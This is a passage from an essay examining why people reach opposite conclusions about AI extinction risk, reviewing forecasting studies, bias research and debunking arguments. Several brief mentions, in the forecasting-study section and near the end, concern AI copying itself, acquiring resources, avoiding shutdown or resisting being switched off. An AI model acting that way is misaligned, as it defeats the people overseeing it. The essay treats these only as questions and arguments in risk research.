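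Hope for AI's benefits is another motive on this side. Barnett expects AI to save a great many lives, and someone who expects that has a reason to want it to be safe. The experiment on gains and losses suggests that such hopes may distort judgement less than fear does, but its stakes were only 50 pence a round, far smaller than the stakes with AI.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the opposite accusation in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared people who want restrictions on AI to the supporters of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Some of Prohibition's supporters were "Baptists", who sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, and others were "bootleggers", who made money from the ban. He said the bootleggers of the AI debate are people who receive salaries or grants to warn about AI, and company bosses who hope regulation will keep out competitors.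 He also said that some scientists exaggerate the danger of their own work to make it seem important, that the movement around AI risk resembles a cult, and that every major new technology sets off a panic. These charges cover income, status, group loyalty and fear of change. Andreessen's firm invests heavily in AI, so a reader could accuse him of a financial motive too.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research group Google Brain, made a similar charge about companies in 2023, saying that some large firms were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with freely available models. If he is right, working for an AI company can be a motive for sounding alarmed as well as for sounding calm. But executives who play up a danger they don't believe in are lobbying, and evidence of that isn't evidence of motivated reasoning, in which people sincerely believe their conclusions.

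Some people in the AI safety community admit they have motives for believing AI is dangerous. They are loyal to friends who share their views, and having predicted disaster in public, they would like to be proved right, or at least not look foolish. They say they also have a strong motive to believe the opposite. Many are technology enthusiasts who would love to conclude that AI is safe, because they expect it to cure diseases that threaten their families. They say they are tempted to overrate reassuring arguments but still conclude that AI is dangerous. This is a fair point about people who came to AI safety as optimists, but it is weaker for someone who already disliked the technology industry.

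No published study appears to have measured any of these motives and tested whether they affect what people believe about AI risk. The obvious study would compare employees of AI companies with similarly trained people who work elsewhere. But if the employees were less worried, that could be because less worried people are more likely to apply for those jobs, or because the employees know more about how the systems work.

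For a better comparison, researchers could survey applicants to AI companies before they hear back, then return a year later to compare those who only just got a job with those who only just missed one. The two groups should have begun with much the same beliefs, so self-selection could not explain a later gap, though what the new employees had learned at work still could. To test for motivated reasoning, researchers could use Thaler's method. They would ask both groups a factual question to which one camp would prefer a particular answer, such as what share of AI researchers think extinction fairly likely, and then tell them that their midpoint was too high or too low. If new employees trusted the reassuring message more than the alarming one and the others didn't, the job would probably have made them want to believe that AI is safe, as well as teaching them about it.

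### An explanation that fits everyone

Motivated reasoning explains both camps better than the other mechanisms do, because it can lead people to either conclusion, depending on what they want. Likelihood insensitivity should pull the two sides together, and ambiguity aversion leads to restraint only if restraint seems the more predictable option. An explanation should also name something on which the camps differ, and an investor and a campaigner plainly want different things.

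That flexibility is also its main weakness, because most people in the debate have motives on both sides. Irving, who worked at two leading AI companies, thinks extinction is about as likely as not. Motivated reasoning could explain his alarm, since he later worked for a government body concerned with AI risk, and alarming predictions attract attention. But it could have explained calm equally well, given his years in the industry, so his view is not evidence for the explanation.

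The same thing happens with people who change their minds. When Bengio became worried, his earlier calm looked like the result of a wish to feel good about his work. If he became calm again, a critic could say that the worry had been too unpleasant to bear. (It doesn't help that people are quicker to suspect such motives in their opponents than in themselves.)

The account can be tested if researchers say in advance which motive should have the strongest effect. They might predict, for example, that employees will worry less about AI as their shares rise in value, and more again after selling them. If employees' views didn't follow their holdings, income would be a poor explanation for them, and it would be cheating to switch to loyalty to colleagues after seeing the results. Researchers could also vary how clear the evidence is. Both Kunda's account and the experiments with shocks imply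 that people's wishes should affect their beliefs less on narrow questions they can check, such as whether a particular model passed a particular test, than on whether AI will end in disaster. If investors and campaigners disagreed just as much about the test result with the data in front of them, something other than unclear evidence would have to explain their disagreement.

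## What studies of people who disagree about AI risk have found

Three recent studies looked at people who hold or are forming opinions on AI risk. One team had forecasters with opposing views argue for eight weeks, another compared the arguments of podcast guests, and a third surveyed an audience before and after a talk. The results are compatible with bias, but what people already knew or assumed is a simpler explanation for each.

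### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in full in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and published an article on it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. The 11 skeptics were nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, and two experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The 11 concerned participants worked on AI safety or knew the field well, and the organisers expected them to give estimates above 10%.

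The participants argued on an online forum and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They forecast the probability of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The skeptics had little to do with that fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4.

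Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement:

1. The groups had not engaged with each other enough, or did not understand each other's arguments.
2. They expected different things to happen by 2030.
3. They expected different things to happen in the longer term.
4. They disagreed about matters that go beyond AI.

Misunderstanding seems unlikely to explain the disagreement. At the end of the study, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's account of its opponents' arguments mostly matched what the opponents said. One difference was that skeptics were much more likely than the concerned group to name precaution, a reason to act carefully, as a good argument for concern. The concerned group mostly gave reasons to expect disaster.

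Expectations for 2030 explained little. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions whose answers might change people's minds. The best for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Take two participants with the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, whose forecasts of catastrophe were 0.2% and 22.9%. If the answer was yes, they would be 30.3 points apart, and if it was no, 19.2. Combining their views gives a 22% chance of a yes, so the gap they should expect is

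$$0.22 \times 30.3 + 0.78 \times 19.2 \approx 21.6$$

That is about one point, or roughly 5%, less than the original 22.7. Most of the drop would come from Yael becoming less worried if METR found nothing.

This is partly arithmetic, because a forecast should equal the average of the forecasts a person expects to make later. Someone at 0.1% can't, without contradiction, expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever going above 1%, so no question about 2030 could be expected to move the median skeptic far.

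The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, with medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned. They also gave similar chances that AI would do severe harm within a thousand years. This covered extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average wellbeing below 4 out of 10. Their median forecasts differed mainly in when they expected the harm:

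| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The agreement is partly a result of grouping different harms together. The median forecast for AI deliberately causing human extinction by 2100 was 12% among the concerned participants and 0.02% among the skeptics. Still, the agreement shows that the skeptics did not expect AI to be harmless. Several thought their own forecasts were worryingly high, and one said that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

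### What each camp assumes at the start

The remaining explanation, that the two groups disagree about more than AI, is the most relevant to why people draw opposite conclusions from the same uncertainty. Skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, so extinction within a century would be very surprising. Concerned participants tended to start from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as when large mammals disappeared after humans reached most continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while skeptics wanted real demonstrations of danger.

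These assumptions affect which claims people think need more proof. Rosenberg and colleagues report that both groups accepted the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptical group thought it was the claim that AI will kill off humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans will go on living safely beside something smarter.

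A concerned participant called Teshi described the difference as "default-success" against "default-failure". A skeptic lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplies their probabilities. A concerned person lists the things that must go right for humanity to survive and multiplies those. Suppose each list has five steps, and each step has a 50% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The skeptic gets

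$$0.5^5 \approx 3\%$$

as the chance of extinction, and the concerned person gets the same 3% as the chance of survival. The other 94% covers futures in which some things go wrong and others go right. Each person assigns all of those to their own default. This could be a bias, but it could also follow from a belief about causes, because it matters whether a single failure would be enough to kill everyone or people would have time to correct it.

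Blake, the skeptic from the earlier example, reached the same point in a call with a concerned participant called Wesley. Blake put the danger at about one in a thousand, yet didn't know whether researchers would invent adequate safeguards in time. Wesley couldn't see how such a low figure followed from that. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for countless possibilities nobody had thought of, and Blake agreed that this might be fair. "Why does the complexity save you?" Wesley asked, wondering why nearly all the surprises should leave humans alive if nobody can predict what will happen. Wesley pointed out that most random rearrangements of the universe's atoms would contain no humans, and concluded that forecasters have to reason from what they do know. The moderator thought the dispute came down to whether one expects things to be fine or bad by default.

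Partition dependence could be influencing Blake's judgment, since dividing the future into countless unnamed possibilities leaves only a small share of the probability for catastrophe. Blake suspected the other side of bias, thinking that concerned participants found it much easier to imagine catastrophes than harmless futures, and that people focus on the period before 2100 because it matches a human lifetime. Nobody tested either suspicion.

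Rosenberg and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for why the groups hardly changed their views. The groups started from different assumptions, got little new evidence from their discussions about what AI will do, and didn't trust each other's judgement. If three out of five named safety researchers halved their estimates of the danger, the concerned group would become much less worried, but the median skeptic would not change their forecast. The most informative question for skeptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people treat a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of new evidence than that they follow their group out of loyalty. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much motivated reasoning or personality contributed.

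This kind of stubbornness also occurs outside debates about AI. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 projects in which scientific opponents had designed studies together. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theories, though many refined their views. All of them had completed or nearly completed their projects, so the sample may understate how stubborn scientific opponents are in general. The lack of movement on AI needs no special explanation, though it could still reflect bias.

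Neither group has yet shown a better forecasting record than the other. In September 2025 the institute checked 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had since resolved (Forecasting Research Institute, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). Superforecasters and experts did about equally well across all topics. The check covered the tournament's 169 participants, who included all 11 skeptics but were mostly other people. Superforecasters and experts both expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts said 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

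Such surprises may do little to settle the argument. In the 2023 project, seven of the eight concerned participants who answered said they would become more worried if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, while six of the nine skeptics said they would not change their forecasts. The institute hopes to learn from its questions about 2030, which are still open, whether people who forecast well over five to eight years see the long-term danger differently from those who don't (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*).

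### Where podcast guests part ways

Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed strongly may not be typical. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined a larger group by using language models to extract arguments from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk: 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. They then paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs by the same speaker, and judged the two conclusions incompatible in 82% of pairs.

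For these pairs, the models identified the basic disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. Koçak and colleagues compared how often each kind of premise was in dispute with how often speakers used it:

| Kind of premise | Share of basic disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% | 29% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 11% |
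| Present or past facts | 19% | 39% |
| Values | 11% | 17% |

Yann LeCun, an optimistic AI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimistic one, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. More generally, pessimists expected machines to develop goals that nobody intended, while optimists thought that designed systems would lack the drives that evolution gave to animals.

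This supports the simpler explanation that people reach opposite conclusions because they have different theories about how AI works. It also counts a little against explanations based on preferences. If the two sides differed only in how much they disliked unknown odds, they should make similar forecasts but disagree about which risks are acceptable. However, most of the conclusions were about how dangerous AI is, not whether to pause it, so differences in preferences had less chance to show.

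The evidence can't rule out motivated reasoning. If Kunda is right that people look for reasons that would persuade an outsider, a guest who wants AI to be safe will say that machines lack evolved drives, without mentioning that wish, and his argument will appear in the models as a causal premise. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do, and they note that what people say may differ from the reasoning that convinced them.

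The method also raises doubts. Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models inferred 42.5% of the value premises in the whole collection by assuming that each speaker's argument was coherent. Two people who reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments found nothing invented and had no reservations about 196. Still, most of the paired speakers never debated each other, and a conversation might have cleared up some of their differences or revealed new ones. The guests of one technology podcast also don't represent everyone with a view on AI.

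Koçak and colleagues hope that disputes about forecasts and causes will narrow as evidence accumulates. The 2023 project gives some reason to doubt this, since answering even its best question was expected to close only a twentieth of the gap.

### Before and after a talk at Harvard

People new to the subject may change their views more easily. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised objections. The event lasted about an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports answers from 89 people who completed a survey before and after it. Respondents estimated the probability that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded.

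The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which sounds dramatic. But people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved by only one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The changes depended on how much people said they already knew:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
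|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The figure for experts comes from two people. The rest of the pattern is what we would expect if people were learning, because someone who already knows an argument has little reason to react to hearing it again. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most. But if regular readers could already picture the catastrophe, a vivid talk would also affect newcomers most, by making the catastrophe easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely (the availability heuristic). The pattern therefore doesn't distinguish learning from bias.

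The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the results cover only about half of the roughly 180 people present. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Few skeptics probably took part, so the survey is weak evidence of how skeptics would have responded.

The study also had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had spent an hour thinking about the question or felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Kestin and Soares, who were themselves the moderator and the speaker, acknowledge the possible social pressure and say that anonymous answers reduce it only somewhat. To measure the effect of the arguments, researchers could randomly assign people to Soares's talk, a skeptic's talk or a talk on another subject.

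Even the starting figure of 50% is hard to interpret. The seven ranges were symmetrical, so people who picked among them at random would average 50%, close to the audience's 50.5%. The middle range was also labelled "roughly a coin flip", which may have attracted people who had no idea. When AI researchers wrote in their own numbers for a similar question in a 2023 survey, their median was 5%. Most of that gap probably comes from who attended and from the assumption that companies proceed unimpeded, but the list of answers could also have contributed through partition dependence.

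### An experiment that could tell the explanations apart

None of the three teams varied how uncertain people were or measured the biases that might explain their conclusions. Giving some people a vaguer report about AI would not be enough, because unbiased people also rely more on their starting assumptions when evidence is thin. Suppose a skeptic starts with a 1% estimate that a technology will fail and a concerned person with 40%, and each treats that estimate as worth ten trials. Their new estimate should be

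$$\frac{10 \times \text{starting estimate} + \text{failures}}{10 + \text{trials}}$$

If they learn of 20 failures in 200 trials, their estimates become 9.6% and 11.4%, whereas if they learn of 1 failure in 10, they become 5.5% and 25%. The failure rate is the same in both cases, but the smaller sample leaves their estimates much further apart, even though neither person has made a mistake.

A better experiment would begin with an invented technology, such as a new industrial process, so that nobody had an opinion about it. Everyone would read the same background and give a starting estimate of the chance of disaster. Researchers would then randomly vary several things:

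- whether the test results cover 200 trials or 10
- whether the question mentions two outcomes or several, most of them harmless
- whether a description of the possible disaster is vivid or dry
- whether the process runs unless someone stops it, or stays off unless someone starts it
- whether the participant earns a bonus if the process proves safe, if it proves dangerous, or in neither case.

Participants would estimate the chance of disaster and, separately, choose whether to go ahead. A computer would then decide the outcome at a known rate, and people would win or lose real money. To discourage hedging, the researchers could pay each person either for accuracy or for the outcome, picked at random afterwards. Participants would also make Ellsberg's bets on urns, to measure their dislike of unknown odds. The explanations predict different results:

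| Explanation | Estimate of disaster | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Partition dependence | Higher when the question mentions two outcomes | Follows the estimate |
| Ambiguity aversion | No change | Those who avoid unknown odds favour the option with the narrower range, especially after 10 trials |
| Omission and status quo bias | No change | Favours the assigned default |
| Affect and availability | Higher after the vivid description | Follows the estimate |
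| Motivated reasoning | Moves towards the outcome that pays, especially after 10 trials | Follows the estimate |
| Starting assumptions alone | Depends only on the background and test results | Follows the estimate |

Researchers could test starting assumptions directly by telling some participants instead that the process resembles earlier ones that nearly always failed. If that change divided people far more than all the others did, bias would be a less important explanation.

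These results would show what can change a judgement, but not why the camps disagree about AI. To study that, researchers would question the same people about AI some months earlier, including how likely they think catastrophe is, whether they want a pause, which futures they can think of, what they expect if nobody intervenes, and whether they think AI is more like past inventions or a successor species. Each person would then judge several fictional technologies, so that researchers could measure how strongly each bias affects that person and check whether the people most prone to a bias hold the views on AI that it predicts.

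The study would need about 400 people in each camp to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.2, and many more to detect differences in how strongly a bias affects the two camps. It should be a registered report, because running so many tests would give researchers more chances to find an effect by luck. If what people compare AI to predicted their conclusions and the measured biases added nothing to the prediction, the simpler explanation, that people disagree because they compare AI to different things, would be better.

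## Whether a psychological explanation discredits a conclusion

If researchers found that one of these biases helps explain why some people fear AI and others don't, readers might be tempted to dismiss the conclusions of whichever camp had the bias. Philosophers call this a *debunking argument*, meaning one that treats the cause of a belief as a reason to doubt it.

### From the cause of a belief to a loss of confidence

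Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether AI is dangerous has no good reason for the answer, because the coin would have landed the same way whether or not AI was dangerous. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, calls such a process "off track", meaning that it doesn't track the truth. In the case of AI, the argument runs like this:

1. A certain process explains why a person believes that AI will be catastrophic, or that it will be safe.
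2. That process would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. The process therefore gives the person no reason to hold the belief.
4. Unless the person has some other reason, their confidence should fall.

Partition dependence can fit these steps well. A person who says 50% only because the question had two possible answers would have said 50% about any other disaster too.

How far should confidence fall? Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous, and then hears an expert say that it is. The reader believes that an expert who follows the evidence would say this 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it weren't. Let *b* be the probability that this particular expert would have said it regardless. The reader's new estimate should be

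$$\frac{0.2\,[b + 0.9(1-b)]}{0.2\,[b + 0.9(1-b)] + 0.8\,[b + 0.3(1-b)]}$$

This comes to 43% if the expert is certainly unbiased, 27% if *b* is one half, and 20% if the expert is certainly biased. Proof of bias therefore returns the reader to the original 20% and gives no reason to think that AI is safe.

Kahane makes the same point about debunking arguments in general. They can show that someone isn't justified in believing something, but not that the belief is false, and they sometimes work against both sides of a dispute. If psychologists debunked both the alarm and the calm about AI, everyone would again have to admit they don't know, and governments would still have to decide what to do.

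### Causes, reasons and the genetic fallacy

Some writers have suggested that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Kahane thinks it would be absurd to reject the ideas on that basis, because Marx gave reasons for them and a critic has to find fault with those reasons. Treating a claim's origin as proof that it is wrong is called the *genetic fallacy*.

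But the origin of a belief is relevant when there are no further reasons to examine, as with a hunch, or when we are taking someone's word for something. Anyone can assess Irving's arguments about what AI systems may be able and motivated to do, whatever led him to them. But those arguments don't establish a figure of exactly 50%. A reader who adopts that figure is trusting Irving's judgement, so evidence that his judgement was distorted would matter.

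The first step of the argument also requires an irrelevant cause to explain the belief so fully that the truth could have had no influence on it. Kahane notes that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no objection to relativity. Someone might start worrying about AI because of a frightening film and later find good arguments that would have persuaded them anyway. An outsider can't easily tell this person from one who has merely collected respectable arguments for a fear, as Kunda thinks motivated people do. Unlike the second person, the first would give up the belief if the arguments turned out to be bad.

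### Showing that a particular person is biased

People can easily convince themselves that an opponent must be biased. They think they have good reasons for their own view, so they infer that the opponent is wrong. If the opponent is clever, has seen the same evidence and hasn't made a careless slip, they conclude that only bias can explain the mistake. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, calls this reasoning "dogmatic dismissal" and objects that it would let anyone dismiss every opponent, including those who know more.

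Ballantyne prefers an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a school music contest, you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel, but the man beside you thinks the opposite. Then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can now discount his opinion without relying on your own view of the performances, because parents are generally poor judges of their own children. But Ballantyne adds that if the father is also a professional contest judge, trained to avoid favouring his own students, you may no longer have a good reason to discount what he says.

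A critic therefore needs evidence that a factor tends to bias judgements of this kind and that it applies to this person, and should know of nothing that counteracts it. The experiments on bias help mainly with the first requirement, and only if their results carry over to AI. They measure average tendencies, which are often small and which some people don't share. An engineer's shares in an AI company would help with the second requirement, but a critic would also have to consider whether she has a record of publishing results that embarrassed her employer. Ballantyne concludes that once we see what debunking requires, we will often lack good grounds for debunking people who disagree with us.

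### Lopsided conclusions that need no bias

A walker finds an unfamiliar mushroom and leaves it alone because it might be poisonous. Later she buys an unfamiliar kind of apple in a shop. She has drawn opposite conclusions from "I don't know what this is", and both are sensible. She knows that some wild mushrooms kill people and that shops rarely sell poisonous fruit. She also loses little by going without the mushroom.

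People who say that nobody knows how AI will turn out still know something about earlier inventions, extinct species and how current models behave. Such knowledge partly shaped the starting assumptions that divided the forecasters in 2023. Someone who says that nobody knows, yet concludes that AI will turn out well or badly, may therefore be relying on evidence they haven't mentioned.

Unequal stakes can justify an unequal burden of proof. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the burden of proof should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. He borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting the innocent is worse. Price thinks wrongly ignoring an existential risk would be so harmful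 that anyone who wants to set it aside needs an exceptionally strong case.

Price compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a standard closer to that of commercial aviation, where he estimates about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He calls this a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk. Even the median skeptic's estimate in the 2023 forecasting project, 0.12%, was about 12,000 times that limit.

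But a low bar for taking a danger seriously doesn't imply an equally low bar for every precaution. Suppose a catastrophe would do harm *L*, and a precaution costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the risk. The precaution is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is greater than

$$\frac{C}{rL}$$

Suppose the catastrophe would do 1,000,000 units of harm. Research whose drawbacks amount to 10 units and which removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.01%. A long pause whose drawbacks amount to 50,000 units and which removes half the risk is worthwhile only if the probability is above 10%. Someone who puts the probability at 1% should therefore want the research and oppose the pause. These figures are invented, and a person who counts the loss of all future generations will use a much larger figure for the harm, which lowers both thresholds.

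Risk-skeptical people can reply that the number of imaginable disasters is endless. If each deserved costly precautions just because it would be terrible, a society could do nothing else. Price considers a version of this objection known as *Pascal's mugging*, after a story in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous but extremely improbable reward. He accepts that the objection is reasonable, and says that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm. He doesn't think it applies to AI, because the probabilities people have claimed are "very far from tiny".

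This is a good answer to someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% and still wants to ignore it. It is weaker against someone who doubts that the claimed probabilities mean anything. That person can point out that there is no limit to the disasters we can imagine, but at most 1,000 of them can each have a 0.1% chance of being the one that ends humanity. Most must be far less likely than that, so anyone who gives AI a higher figure needs a reason to single it out. Many people worried about AI risk think they have one, such as the past success of more intelligent species.

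The other reply is that restraint also has harms, which may be catastrophic, so Price's principle applies to a pause as well. Unequal stakes favour caution about AI only if the worst results of going ahead are worse or more likely than those of holding back.

### Two ways of reporting the same uncertainty

Sometimes two people seem to disagree about the danger of AI when they are only following different customs for stating a probability. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes two such customs. Under *inside view norms*, people report the probability that their own picture of the world implies. Under *Knightian norms*, they first adjust it for possible flaws or gaps in that picture that they can't account for directly. For example, a person who can't imagine any plausible future in which humans and aliens cooperate might still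 put the chance at 10% or 30%, because nobody can think of everything. Ngo calls these possible flaws and gaps "Knightian uncertainty", though the term, named after the economist Frank Knight, usually means ambiguity.

Suppose two people have studied AI together and agree that their analysis implies a 90% chance of catastrophe. One reports 90%. The other gives the analysis only 40% of the weight and otherwise falls back on a general expectation of 5%, and so reports

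$$0.4 \times 90\% + 0.6 \times 5\% = 39\%$$

An observer might call the first person an alarmist, although the two disagree only about how far to trust their analysis. A commenter on Ngo's post pointed out that doubting one's analysis is reassuring only if there is reason to be reassured when the analysis is wrong. If the second person fell back on 90%, doubting the analysis would not change their estimate.

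Ngo thinks the clearest way to report an uncertain view is in three parts: true, false and unknown. In practice, he says, people often add the unknown part to "false", where "true" is the side they think has the burden of proof. He calls this habit unprincipled. It can lead someone to opposite conclusions from the same beliefs. A person might assign 30% to catastrophe, 10% to survival and 60% to "I can't say". If she thinks those predicting catastrophe must prove their case, she reports a 30% chance of catastrophe. If she thinks those building AI must prove theirs, she reports a 10% chance of survival, which sounds like a 90% chance of catastrophe.

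He believes these differences made his debate with Yudkowsky less productive, and he advises people to describe their analysis before giving a number. A listener who hears "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive" is likely to ask about the paths, rather than argue about whether anyone can know such a thing, which is the likely response to "90%".

But another commenter doubted that this would have helped with Cowen, who thinks society should stay optimistic about the unknown because that has worked before. Ngo agreed that people disagree deeply about how much allowance to make for the unknown, but wasn't sure that this matters much once they discuss the details. In the 2023 project, people discussed the details for eight weeks, and the gap barely closed. Different reporting customs may explain some disputes between strangers, but probably not the disagreement in that project.

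### Seeing bias in the other camp

People see bias in others much more easily than in themselves, a tendency psychologists call the *bias blind spot*. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described eight biases to 24 Stanford students and asked how strongly they and the average American showed each one. On a nine-point scale, the students gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Another group of students gave themselves an average of 5.05 and their classmates 5.85.

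Telling people about a bias did little to help them recognize it in themselves. In a second study, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than their average fellow student on traits such as dependability and selfishness. After reading that most people overrate themselves in this way, only 19 of the 79 accepted that they had done so.

In a third study, pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence, and one student in each pair was randomly given a high score and the other a low one. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test more valid than their partner did. Students in these pairs thought the scores had influenced their partner's opinion of the test more than their own (4.30 versus 3.57 on a seven-point scale). They were probably right that their partners had been influenced, but wrong to think that they themselves had been influenced less.

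The main finding has held up well. Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the first two studies in 2021 with participants from Hong Kong and the United States, and again found that people thought themselves less biased than others (d = 1.00). People also claimed fewer ordinary shortcomings, such as putting things off (d = 0.34), which the original study had not found. *The Bias Blind Spot*, the study's entry in FORRT's replication atlas, codes the result as mixed, but the replication differed from the original on the shortcomings, not the blind spot.

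The cause of the gap is less clear. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, found it again in two experiments with 1,057 people, but suspected that the instructions produce part of it. Participants read that people in general show a bias and then rate the average person on it, so a high rating may only mean that they believed what they had just read. People who scored higher on tests of reasoning also had slightly larger blind spots, apparently not because they were more resistant to the biases.

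Dislike widens the gap between how biased people think they are and how biased they think others are. In *Everyone I don't like is biased* (2026), Democrats and Republicans saw themselves as somewhat less biased than members of their own party, but much less biased than their political opponents. Disagreement alone may be enough to make people suspect bias. Pronin and colleagues suggest that people who think they see the world objectively look for a reason when someone disagrees with them, and usually decide that the other person is biased. According to *When disagreement gets ugly* (2008), people who see their opponents as biased then act in ways that escalate the conflict, which makes each side look more biased to the other.

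None of these studies asked about AI. But if people tend to see bias in anyone who disagrees with them, then people worried about AI risk would accuse skeptics of wishful thinking, and skeptics would accuse them of panic, whether or not either accusation was true. The debunking argument then applies to the accusations too. Andreessen and his critics may have the motives they see in each other, but their perceptions are weak evidence of this. Independent evidence, such as a forecast that changes whenever the forecaster's shares do, would be much stronger.

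### A test to try on oneself

People can check their own reasoning by trying the same argument on a technology they feel the opposite way about. Someone who likes AI but dislikes the idea of cooling the planet by spraying particles high into the atmosphere could say of the spraying, "Nobody knows how this will turn out, so we should go ahead." Someone who fears AI but has high hopes for gene therapy could say of the therapy, "Nobody knows how this will turn out, so we should stop." If the conclusion now seems wrong, uncertainty alone can't have been enough to support it for AI.

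Judging the two cases together may help. Wang and Jeon (2020), in *Bias in bias recognition*, found that people no longer saw more bias in others than in themselves when they made predictions about both at the same time. Comparing two technologies is a different task, so this is only a hint that the method would work there.

The next step is to say how the two cases differ. A risk-concerned person might answer that a faulty gene therapy harms the patients who receive it, while an advanced AI might resist being switched off. An AI enthusiast might answer that the particles would affect everyone's weather, while a company can withdraw a faulty model. These are claims about the technologies, so other people can check and dispute them. Like the reversal test, this test can only show that a reason is missing. A person who can't name any difference may still be right about AI, but needs another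 reason to think so.
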